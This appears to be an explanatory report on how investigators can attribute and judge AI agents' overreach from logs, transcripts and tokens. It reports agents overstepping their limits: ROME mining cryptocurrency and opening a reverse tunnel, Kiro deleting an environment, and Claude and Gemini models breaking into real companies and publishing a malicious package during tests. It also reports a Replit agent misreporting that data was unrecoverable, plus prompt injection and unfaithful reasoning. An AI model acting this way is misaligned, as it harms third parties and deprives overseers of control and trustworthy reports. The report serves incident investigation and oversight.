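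Suppose agents overreach in 5% of runs where a login fails and in 0.1% of other runs. The same agents would then overreach in about 0.15% of all runs at a company where logins fail in 1% of runs, and in about 1.1%, roughly seven times as often, at a company where logins fail in 20%. These figures are invented, and a real calculation would also have to include how long the runs are, how much access the credentials give and how much contact the agents have with other agents.

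A company could estimate directly how often its agents overreach by having people compare a random sample of runs with what each task was supposed to involve. The estimate would still miss any overreach that the records did not capture. AISI noticed its own incident only because general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. An agent that used an ordinary connection might not have set off that alert.

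## What the logs record and what they leave out

When no alert goes off, an investigator has to start from the records that systems routinely store. An agent can leave traces in five places, and several organisations may hold those traces.

### Five places to look

| Record | What it can establish | Who holds it | How long it tends to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving system's audit log | Which account did what to which object, and whether the system allowed it | The company that runs the system, often an outside vendor | Often months, depending on the product and subscription |
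| Identity provider's log | When an account logged in or obtained a token, and with what permissions | The operator or its login vendor | Often weeks to months |
| Host machine's records | Which program ran, which files it opened and where it connected | Whoever runs the machine | As long as the machine, unless it sends copies elsewhere |
| Agent's transcript | The instruction, reasoning, tool calls and results | The operator or the agent's vendor | As long as the holder chooses, if anyone saved it |
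| Model provider's records | What text the model received and produced, and for which customer | The company that runs the model | As the contract allows, sometimes not at all |

The lifetimes are only rough, because settings and contracts differ so much.

The receiving system's log is usually the strongest evidence that an action took place, because the agent normally cannot edit it. The identity provider, the service that checks logins and issues tokens, records when a program obtained a token but not what the program then did with it. A fixed key that never expires may leave no trace in the identity provider's log after the day somebody created it.

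The host machine's records can distinguish programs that share an account because they show which program opened the connection. But on a workflow's runner, those records last only as long as the job unless the firm copies them.

A transcript covers only what passed between the model and its tools. If an agent writes a script that edits 30 repositories and then runs it, the transcript may show one tool call while the code host logs 30 changes. The model provider's records can show that the model wrote a particular call, but not that the call ran as written, because the software around the model may have blocked or altered it.

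An investigator usually needs several of these records together, so the one kept for the shortest time limits how far back the inquiry can go. Suppose a firm's code host keeps entries for 180 days, its identity provider for 30 and its agent software for 14. If a customer complains 45 days after an incident, only the code host's entry is left, with nothing to connect it to a run or an instruction. Delays that long are realistic, since Cline's rogue release came 58 days after the company launched its issue agent, and OpenAI had to go back from July to April to find the first file an agent had stored on its registry proxy.

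### One line from a shared account

At the invented firm, release-service installed a faulty version of the billing program at 02:14. Suppose that eight minutes earlier the code host had logged a push, which sends saved changes to a repository:

`2026-09-14T02:06:31Z account=svc-repo action=push repo=billing result=allowed`

The line establishes that some program presented a valid credential for svc-repo and that the host accepted a change to the billing code. It leaves out most of what the investigator wants to know:

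- **Which program called.** The update agent, the licence automation and the release automation all use svc-repo.
- **Which run.** The agent may have run dozens of times that night.
- **What task it was on.** Updating a component and rewriting the billing code both appear as a push.
- **On whose instruction.** This could be an engineer, another agent or a stranger whose text the agent had read.
- **What happened just before.** The program may have tried another credential first and been refused.

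The firm could recover some of the missing information from other data. For example, if the log included a network address and the three programs ran on different machines, the firm could tell them apart by address.

### The same line with a delegated token

A delegated token names both the person who granted the authority and the agent that is using it. South describes how this works in a JSON Web Token, a common format that holds a signed set of statements called claims. The subject claim, "sub", names the person, and the actor claim, "act", names the agent. A checkpoint in front of the system, such as a gateway, reads both and writes them to the log:

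`2026-09-14T02:06:31Z sub=h.berg act=update-agent action=push repo=billing result=allowed`

This rules out the other two automations and gives the investigator a person to ask. If each run of the agent has its own identifier, the investigator can also use the entry to find the right transcript.

Even with the new line, a reader can't tell whether H. Berg asked for this change. Berg authorised the agent, but perhaps months ago, when setting up a nightly schedule. The line also still omits the task.

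Some systems may record less than this. Where an older system cannot read such a token, South suggests that a gateway can exchange it for the plain key the system expects. The gateway then logs both names but the older system logs only the key, so somebody must match the two logs. If one agent passes work to another, the last system in the chain has to verify every step back to the user, which South treats as a major unsolved challenge. An agent that clicks through web pages in the user's own browser may present no token of its own, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell that agent's actions from the user's.

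### Entries that never appeared

A log can also omit an action altogether, as happened in 2025 with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions about a company's documents. When Copilot read a file for a user, the audit log normally recorded the interaction and identified the file. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the log showed nothing if the user asked Copilot to summarize the file without linking to it.

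Heise online's *AI assistant* describes the researcher, Zack Korman, as the chief technology officer of a software start-up. Heise reports that the request produced an empty log entry, while Korman says the log itself was empty. The difference would matter to an investigator, because an empty entry at least shows that somebody used Copilot then.

Korman gives this sequence:

- **4 July:** He noticed the fault while testing a product feature that relied on the log, and reported it to Microsoft.
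- **10 July:** Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case status still said that it was trying to reproduce the fault.
- **2 August:** Microsoft said that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish the next day.
- **14 August:** Microsoft told him on a call that it had no plans to disclose the fault.

According to Korman, Microsoft rated the fault "important" but not "critical", and declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. It explained that the fix would reach Copilot automatically and customers did not need to act. Repairing a log does not restore the entries missing from earlier months, so this reasoning fits the fault less well than it would a flaw whose danger ends with the repair. Customers who never hear of the fault will keep treating a missing entry as evidence that nobody opened the file.

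Korman believes that companies that used Copilot before 18 August probably have incomplete logs. He came across the fault by accident, which suggests that others triggered it too, but he could not measure how often. He adds that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found and disclosed the same fault a year earlier.

A separate gap affected the history of agents' settings. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Microsoft's tool for building agents did not log some administrative actions concerning how people shared and published agents, how users logged in to them, and logging itself. An investigator can read an agent's current settings, but needs the history of those settings to establish the permitted scope *P* on the day of an incident.

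### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose ways to measure how much a record can support. For each action that matters to the operator's policies, they assume a true chain of responsibility, which runs from the component that carried out the action back to whoever started the task. Two of their measures compare this chain with the record:

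- *Attribution completeness* is the fraction of these actions for which the record gives the whole chain.
- *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of links that the record gives, counted back from the component that acted and stopping at the first gap.

Suppose the update agent's work on the billing program led to four actions. The last three columns give the number of links an investigator could recover under different conditions:

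| Action | True chain | Shared account | Delegated token | Delegated token, one link deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the component list | update agent ← engineer | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Run the tests | test workflow ← update agent ← engineer | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Merge the change | merge rule ← update agent ← engineer | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Deploy the program | deployment workflow ← merge rule ← update agent ← engineer | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
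| **Attribution completeness** | | **0%** | **100%** | **75%** |
| **Attribution chain depth** | | **1.0** | **3.0** | **2.25** |

With the shared account, no chain can be traced back to the agent, because svc-repo could be any of three programs. With the delegated token, all four chains are complete. In the last column, the firm has deleted the record that connects the deployment to the merge, which breaks one chain and leaves a score of 75%. That score gives the deployment the same weight as a test run, even though it was the only action that reached customers.

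Investigators cannot calculate either measure after an incident because they do not know the true chains. They would also need a complete list of the actions, and the Copilot fault shows why a log may not provide one. A firm could still use the measures in a rehearsal, by carrying out known actions and asking an uninvolved colleague to trace them. *Auditable Agents* defines the measures but does not report either for a real system.

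Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether an agent broke the rule, no matter how many entries there are. At the invented firm, "The update agent may write only to its 40 repositories" is such a rule, because the code host never logs which program made each write.

The paper's experiments address parts of the problem other than logging, and all use tools built by team members. One tool scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. This is weak evidence about logging. Only 134 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier, and when the team scanned OpenClaw, the program that Cline's rogue release installed, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

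One experiment tested Aegis, a checkpoint that examines each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised a false alarm on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It delayed a typical call by 8.3 milliseconds, while a model commonly takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so speed is not a good reason to go without records. But Aegis records only the immediate caller and its session, so it would not show the full chain of callers when agents delegate to one another.

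The remaining experiment tried to recover authorship when the logs are gone. The researchers gave each agent's text a faint statistical pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, this attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, the method scored 21.5–24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. Scores that low might give an investigator a lead but could hardly support a finding. The method also has to be set up before the incident, and it identifies which agent wrote a passage, while disputes are more often about which agent made a tool call.

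A log with good attribution is still weak evidence if somebody could have altered it. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels: none, storage that only accepts additions, entries linked by cryptographic fingerprints so that a change to one breaks the links after it, and signed entries that outsiders can check. A firm that signs an old log after an incident can show only that nobody has changed it since signing. Signing the messages on OpenAI's registry proxy afterward would not have ruled out earlier changes, because agents had administrator access there before responders copied the cache.

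### Tracing by delegation

Even when every agent has its own account, an ordinary log may not show which task an entry belongs to, because one agent may work on two tasks at once. In an example from *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026), an agent's work on two tasks produces six log entries from a document store, a chat service and a company wiki. Tracing software has sorted the entries into two traces, which are sequences of calls that belong to the same operation. An investigator could assign one trace to each task, or assign the chat service's entries to one task and the rest to the other, and both versions would fit the log exactly. Six entries can be divided between two tasks in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each task gets at least one.

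Mishra and Sharad prove in general that if nothing in the log depends on the task, moving an entry from one task to another leaves the log unchanged, so the log cannot be used to determine which task the entry belongs to. This follows almost directly from the assumption. Informed guesses are still useful, since an entry for the sales figures probably belongs to the task of summarising sales, but certainty requires a field, recorded at the time, that identifies the task.

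They propose to add that field at a gateway between the agents and their tools:

1. When a person or service gives an agent a task, the gateway creates a delegation identifier tied to that person or service and to the time.
2. It attaches the identifier to every tool call the agent makes under that delegation.
3. If the agent starts another agent, the new agent's delegation points back to the original one.
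4. The gateway translates each tool's own vocabulary into a few common verbs: read, write, share and invoke.
5. If a call arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks it as unbound, so that an investigator can tell it from a gap in the records.

An investigator can then use a single search to retrieve everything that happened under one delegation, including the work of any agents started along the way.

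To test this, Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents doing three kinds of work: parallel searches across several tools, cooperation between agents, and repeated attempts after failures. They tried to reconstruct each task without the identifier. Grouping log entries by trace recovered a median of 6% of a task's actions in the parallel searches and 4% in the repeated attempts. It recovered all the actions in the cooperative work, because each task there happened to form one connected trace.

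A hybrid method, which also used times, users and tools, recovered a median of 100% in all three. But it left between about 1,100 and 108,000 groupings that fitted the log, so an investigator could not have known which was correct. The paper's text and results table differ on which methods produced some of the other figures, so finer comparisons are unreliable.

The gateway was guaranteed a perfect score because it had recorded the answer in advance, so the experiment measures how poorly the alternatives perform. The score also applies only to calls that pass through the gateway, and each simulated call had an 80% chance of doing so. An agent that finds a colleague's token and contacts a service directly would leave no entry at the gateway, although the service's own log might show the colleague's name.

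*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a system that would record which rules applied to each action, where the software checked them and what the result was. It links the actions of cooperating agents in a tree, so that responsibility can still be traced after each handover. Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing task. The test shows that the mechanism can work, but gives little evidence of how well it would handle a company's real rules.

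### How many organisations can trace an agent

A survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 28% of organisations can reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system across all environments". The Alliance collected 285 responses online from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

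Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) describes the same figure as the share that can trace actions to a "human sponsor", which is a stricter standard. A firm that can trace every action only to a service account meets the Alliance's wording but not Strata's. If respondents answered the question in the Alliance's wording, the share that can trace actions to a person may be below 28%. However, "all environments" is a demanding condition, and a firm that can trace agents in most of its systems should have answered no.

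Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. A more serious weakness is that people were judging their own logs, and many had probably never actually needed to trace an agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) describes a later survey with a consistent result, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

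The 2025 answers also suggest one cause. About 44% of respondents used or planned to use fixed keys for their agents, and 43% used or planned to use usernames and passwords. An ordinary key or password identifies an account, but it can't identify both a person and an agent.

### Privacy, storage and captured secrets

Short log entries take up little storage. Mishra and Sharad's extra fields added 247 bytes to each entry, so an operator with a million tool calls a day would need about 90 gigabytes more a year. Transcripts take up more because they can include whole files and web pages, but the stronger objections to keeping them are about what they contain.

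A transcript normally includes the results of tool calls. If an agent opens a configuration file that contains a password, the password is recorded in the transcript, and anyone who can search the transcripts can find it. A firm that stores years of transcripts ends up with a collection of its own credentials, and an agent with access to the transcripts could use those credentials, as agents have used tokens found elsewhere.

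Software can remove credentials from logs before they are stored, but it may miss some, and it may also remove the evidence of whose credential the agent used. A reasonable compromise is to replace each key with a cryptographic fingerprint. The key's issuer can calculate the same fingerprint to identify the owner, but nobody can log in with the fingerprint. This works for long random keys but is less safe for short passwords, which an attacker could guess and check against the fingerprint.

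Fuller logs that connect every action to an employee also show what that person asked for, when and how often. South warns that making actions traceable for audits can also produce detailed profiles of users across many services. He points to cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has permission without revealing its identity, but fitting them into existing standards is still difficult. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logging conflicts with the principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary. They suggest selective recording and redaction, but have not established which methods would leave enough information for an audit.

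Mishra and Sharad's gateway avoids much of this problem because it does not record the content of prompts or tool results. However, some misuse is visible only in the content. At OpenAI, agents left messages by requesting web pages with made-up names. A log that recorded only the verb and the type of resource would have shown these requests as ordinary reads.

An operator could keep the short entries for a year or more, keep transcripts for a few weeks and restrict access to them, and suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident. That seems sensible for routine work, although the transcripts would already be gone for incidents discovered late. It is probably worth keeping transcripts longer for agents with deployment keys or customer data, where a missing transcript would do the most harm.

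### A complete record of an action nobody intended

Better attribution can make an unintended action look more official. Mishra and Sharad say that their design does not infer intent. If text planted in a document leads an agent to share a file, the gateway attributes the sharing to the user's delegation, because the agent acted under that authority. The record correctly names the user but omits the person who planted the text.

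Surapani and colleagues distinguish the history of who passed authority to whom from the history of where the agent's information came from. A delegated token records part of the history of authority. An investigator who suspects a prompt injection also needs the history of information, because it may show which document the agent read before making the call.

Rules help only to the extent that somebody has written them down. Nian and colleagues limit their method to rules that a machine can check, such as one requiring a user's approval before an agent uses a certain tool. The method does not cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Besanson notes that if the rules omit some type of harmful action, a firm can audit its system correctly against the wrong specification.

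Suppose the invented firm adopts delegated tokens and a gateway, and deletes nothing. An investigator can now trace the push to the billing repository to a single run of the update agent, to H. Berg and to the instruction "keep the components up to date", and attribution completeness is 100%. The run changed how the program rounds totals. A new component version may have required that edit, or the agent may have decided to improve code that nobody had asked it to touch. The log entry would be the same in both cases. The transcript might give a reason, but the investigator may not be able to rely on it.

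## Deciding whether permitted access was misused

When the invented firm's update agent changed the rounding in the billing program, it was following H. Berg's instruction and had permission to edit the file. Customers then got wrong bills, but whether anyone misused the access depends on why the change happened.

### Five explanations for one change

Five explanations fit the log entry equally well:

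| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for it | A message from Berg, sent before the edit, that requests different rounding | A complete set of Berg's messages to the agent with no such request |
| The agent misread the request | An instruction with two plausible readings, one of which includes the edit | A clear ban on such edits that the agent had acknowledged before it acted |
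| The agent chose it unprompted | Nothing the agent received calls for the edit, and similar edits turn up in runs with other tasks | A request that the agent was following, or proof that another program made the edit |
| Planted text directed it | A comment, web page or ticket that asks for the edit and that the agent opened beforehand | A complete copy of what the agent read, with no such text in it |
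| Somebody else held the credential | An edit in the code host's log with no matching tool call in the transcript | A tool call that matches the edit in time, content and source machine |

Ruling out an explanation usually takes more complete records than supporting it. One message from Berg about rounding would be strong evidence that Berg wanted the change. To show that Berg never asked for it, the firm needs the messages from every channel Berg could have used to reach the agent. Similarly, the absence of a tool call for the edit only suggests that the agent was not responsible, since a script the agent wrote may have made the edit.

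An agent's unprompted choice to misuse its access is the hardest explanation to establish, because investigators must do so largely by ruling out the alternatives. If half the records are missing, an investigator may find no request for the action and no text planted to manipulate the agent, and wrongly conclude that the agent was to blame.

An incident can have more than one of these explanations. Suppose the notes for a new component include a planted line saying that totals must now be rounded down. An agent with a narrow instruction might have ignored the line, but one told to keep things up to date could treat the change as part of its job. The vague instruction and the stranger who planted the line would then both have contributed.

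### What a study of OpenClaw recovered

What the agent's software saves determines how many of these explanations an investigator can test. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines this for OpenClaw, the open-source program that Cline's rogue release installed. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that receives its user's messages through apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp and can run commands, control a browser and send email.

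Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time and saved an image of the disk after each. Comparing consecutive images showed them which files each action had created or changed. They also read the program's source code to learn where it stores data.

The session transcript was the most informative source, though it includes only the part of the model's reasoning that the provider returned. For messages that arrived through Telegram, it can also identify the sender's account, which helps show whether the user or someone else gave an instruction. Old copies of the settings file show roughly what the agent was allowed to do on a given day.

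OpenClaw can hand part of a job to a subagent, a temporary helper whose transcript labels the request as coming from the user. An investigator who read only that transcript might conclude that a person had asked for the action. The main agent's transcript records the handover, so the investigator has to read both.

OpenClaw also keeps a separate log of events as it runs. A tool call that appears there but not in the transcript may mean somebody tampered with the transcript. However, OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts up, so a responder who restarts it before copying the disk could destroy the evidence needed for this check.

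Once investigators have the traces, Gruber and Hilgert propose placing each action on a four-step scale:

- **Directly instructed:** the user asked for this action.
- **Interpretively derived:** the agent inferred it from an ambiguous instruction.
- **Autonomously initiated:** the agent started it on its own.
- **Indeterminate:** the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

At the invented firm, a component update would count as directly instructed. The rounding change would count as interpretively derived if the new component had made it necessary, and as autonomously initiated if the agent had decided on its own to improve the code. Until the firm knows which happened, it should record the change as indeterminate.

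The scale doesn't cover actions directed by planted text, because those instructions come from a stranger. It also assumes that the agent took the action. It is therefore of little use until an investigator has established who made the call and whose text the agent was following. Gruber and Hilgert don't report whether two investigators would classify the same action the same way, and they studied only files on disk on one operating system.

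### Chance and repeated runs

Putting an agent back in the same situation may not reveal why it acted as it did, because it may act differently the next time. Gruber and Hilgert could not get OpenClaw to behave identically twice, even after fixing every variable they controlled. When asked for a reminder, it might create a scheduled job or edit a file of recurring tasks.

Gruber and Hilgert identify three reasons an agent's behavior can vary between runs. The model picks its words partly by chance. The text it works from, which OpenClaw assembles from memory and other files, differs slightly each time. Outside services also return different replies at different times. Gruber and Hilgert conclude that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs could not guarantee a single explanation of what the agent did.

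Repeated runs can still make some explanations much more likely than others. Suppose the invented firm finds the planted line about rounding. It restores the agent's original situation and runs it 100 times with the line and 100 times without. The agent changes the rounding in 40 runs with the line and 2 without it. If those rates are accurate and apply to the original run, the probability that the original change depended on the line is at least

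(0.40 − 0.02) / 0.40 = 95%.

If the counts had been 12 and 10, the same calculation would give a minimum of only 17%, and the firm would have learned little about this particular run.

The original situation is hard to restore. OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the exact text it sent to the model, and its memory and settings may have changed since the incident. An investigator can recover earlier versions of files that the agent read or edited, because the transcript contains them, but not changes the user made directly. The firm also needs access to the same version of the model.

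Random variation in an agent's behavior is less of a problem when investigators are trying to determine whether someone else had the credential. Gruber and Hilgert found that configuration files, credential stores and directory layouts stayed the same from run to run. Investigators can also match a tool call to a log entry without knowing why the model made the call.

### ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team training ROME, a language model for agent tasks, had to work out who had caused a burst of policy violations from its training servers. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the violations early one morning. The alerts included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as an outside intruder or badly set controls on outgoing traffic.

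The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with specific episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes showed it starting the tool calls that led to the network activity.

The timing alone might have proved little. If agents on a server run code 30% of the time, the chance that ten unrelated alerts would all fall within those periods is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But if some agent is running code 95% of the time, as could easily happen on a busy training server, the chance is about 60%. The logged tool calls are better evidence because they connect the traffic to what the agent did, not just when it was active.

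This largely rules out an intruder. The team also reports that no task prompt asked for the activity and that the tasks didn't require it. In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer reach back in past the firewall. It also used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which is close to a textbook case of overreach because the processors had been provided for its training.

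*Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning and calls it an instrumental side effect of the agent's use of tools. This explanation is less well supported than the finding that the agent made the calls, because the paper doesn't explain how mining would have helped the agent earn a reward. It also doesn't mention whether the team checked for planted instructions in the files and pages the agent had read. An unprompted choice is the most likely explanation on the published evidence, but others haven't been ruled out.

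### The AWS interruption

In the ROME case, one team held all the records and had no obvious reason to prefer either answer. The dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is harder to judge because Amazon both sells the tool and runs the service that failed.

In December 2025, customers in one region of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, could not use Cost Explorer, which shows their spending. The Financial Times later reported, according to The Decoder, that the AI agent Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the result foreseeable.

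Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It blamed a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts.

These accounts are compatible. Amazon's statement explains why the deletion was possible, but doesn't dispute the employees' account that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The employees' account doesn't contradict Amazon's point about permissions either. According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, they said that Amazon treats its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person.

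Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an agent can come up with that step itself, while an ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote the step into it. The comparison with "any developer tool" therefore hides the disputed part of the story.

The engineer's instruction, Kiro's proposed plan, and any authorisation request with the engineer's answer would probably be enough to determine whether Kiro misused its access. If the engineer asked for a rebuild, Kiro followed the instruction. If the engineer asked for a repair and approved a plan that clearly included deletion, the two share the decision to delete. If the engineer had turned off authorisation requests and asked only for a repair, Kiro either chose to delete or misread the task. Amazon's statement covers none of this, though The Decoder reports that the company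 posted an internal postmortem.

Amazon also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but employees described an earlier incident with another of its AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. Techzine reports that this incident had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon and the employees could both be right if they mean different things by affecting AWS.

Since the interruption, Amazon has required peer review for access to live systems. Peer review would help whichever account of the cause is correct, so Amazon's decision to require it isn't evidence of what the cause was.

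### Tests with the wrong boundary

In the cases that Anthropic and Google disclosed, everyone agrees that the tests were set up wrongly, but people disagree about how much of what happened the mistake explains. Both companies' models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an Israeli testing company, supplied the environments, which had internet access when they should have had none.

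Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three models did with that access:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It did so in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in each run it carried on.
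- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into that company's systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the system had nothing to do with the exercise.

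Using the open connection was within the permitted scope because the environment allowed it. Publishing on PyPI was also technically permitted, since the registry lets account holders upload packages. But attacking the companies' systems through weak passwords and other basic flaws was a break-in. The wrong setting therefore explains how the models got onto the internet much better than it explains what they did there.

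In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, and realistic targets are normal in such exercises, so it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake a real company for a simulated one.

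The September reassessment, which also covers a fourth incident from January, was more critical of the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic now named two failures in the models' reasoning. One was biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* says that Mythos 5's recklessness concerned the company most.

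Anthropic still maintains that the models' only aim was to solve the exercises they were given. But it changed its assessment within six weeks, despite having the best access to the evidence, which is a good reason to treat early verdicts as provisional. Anthropic has also agreed to an eight-week outside investigation by METR, which will have access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents.

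Google's models entered three companies' systems in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, says in TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* that the model guessed credentials for websites it "thought were part of the test" and stopped in all three cases. In one case it guessed a password. In the other two, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, it found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them.

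Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told the Wall Street Journal it didn't regard this as misalignment because the model stopped once it realised what it was doing. Stopping is evidence in the model's favour, but how much it counts depends on how early signs of what it was doing appeared and how far the model went after seeing them. Adkins's statement doesn't include that timing. A model that logs in with another company's credentials has arguably already had a fairly strong sign.

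### The agent's own testimony

Google and Anthropic both rely on claims about what a model thought. Much of the evidence for these claims is text the model wrote, and the value of that text depends partly on when the model wrote it.

An agent's statements after the event are the weakest evidence of whether it misused its access. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

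Lemkin could test that claim by attempting the rollback, but he could not test the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". A model answers a question about its motives by generating a likely reply from the text in its context, and panic is a likely explanation for deleting a database. If an investigator asks in a new session, the model may not have access to the original reasoning.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the earlier reasoning could have influenced the action. But the investigator may not see the original reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries and encrypt or withhold the full version. They found the summaries from one Gemini model informative, but a summary can omit the sentence an investigator needs.

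Even the full text may leave out what drove the model's choice. Gruber and Hilgert cite two 2025 studies that show this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used pairs of opposite questions, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument for each, though the stronger models rarely did.

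These tests used short questions and models that are now old. An agent on a long task has to plan over many steps, which may force more of its real working into the text. But the results are a warning against reading much into silence. Suppose the invented firm thinks it 50% likely that the planted line influenced the rounding change, and the agent's reasoning never mentions the line. If models mention such an influence only 25% of the time, the probability falls only to

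(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%.

Statements that do appear in the text can be more useful. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", so the possibility that it was acting on the real internet had come up. The model then wrote that it must be in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Both were in fact signs that it was on the real internet. The text records this argument but doesn't establish whether it led the model to continue or only excused a choice the model would have made anyway.

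Comparing what an agent wrote with what it did next can help in deciding whether it misused its access. The internal research model wrote that its target was real and then stopped, as we would expect if that conclusion guided its behaviour. Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion and kept going, so believing the target was simulated can't explain the later part of its attack. In two of the four runs, it had reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which might be a sincere misreading of the task or a rationalisation.

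A developer can also examine the model's internal activity, an approach researchers call interpretability. The Next Web reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools in its reassessment. A company that rents a model from a provider can't do this, so it has to rely on the provider or on repeated runs.

### Configuration error or misbehaviour

The best argument for treating overreach as a configuration error is that investigators can check permissions. Amazon could look up the role its engineer was using, but it may never become clear why Kiro acted as it did. Narrowing a permission also works whether the agent misread its task, followed planted instructions or acted unprompted.

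According to The Business Times, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into real companies' systems during tests by the same vendor, Irregular. The obvious common cause is the faulty set-up that the tests shared. Anthropic thinks a prompt clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

But a permission explains only what an agent could do. Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs of Anthropic's first review, but the three incidents came from 6 of them, or about one in 23,500. Many of the other runs may have had a working target and no reason to look elsewhere, so the low rate does not measure restraint. Still, access alone was evidently not enough to cause an incident. The set-up also does not explain why one model stopped when it found that its target was real while another continued. It also accounts poorly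 for agents that broke clear limits, as METR found in OpenAI's July incident.

Those differences are the main argument for calling it misbehaviour. If models with similar access behave differently, the model is part of the cause, and its developer can change it. Anthropic says it will train against the lengths Mythos 5 went to, whatever the model believed. An operator also can't foresee every bad use of a permission that the work requires. ROME needed processors to train, and no sensible administrator would have thought to ban mining cryptocurrency with them.

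Calling an agent's action "misbehaviour" implies that the agent had enough information to know better, which is often in doubt. Anthropic's three incidents involved different scenarios as well as different models, and the company warns that they were not a controlled comparison. For Kiro, the public evidence doesn't show what the engineer asked for, so calling the deletion misbehaviour is a guess. The label also doesn't explain the size of the damage, because the same bad decision would have caused none if the engineer's role had not included permission to delete the environment.

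A firm that sells an agent will usually prefer to blame the settings for an incident, particularly if a customer chose them, while the customer may prefer to blame the agent. Investigators can avoid much of this argument by reporting separately whether the access was broader than the task needed and whether the agent had information that should have stopped it. Whether the access was legally authorised is a further question.

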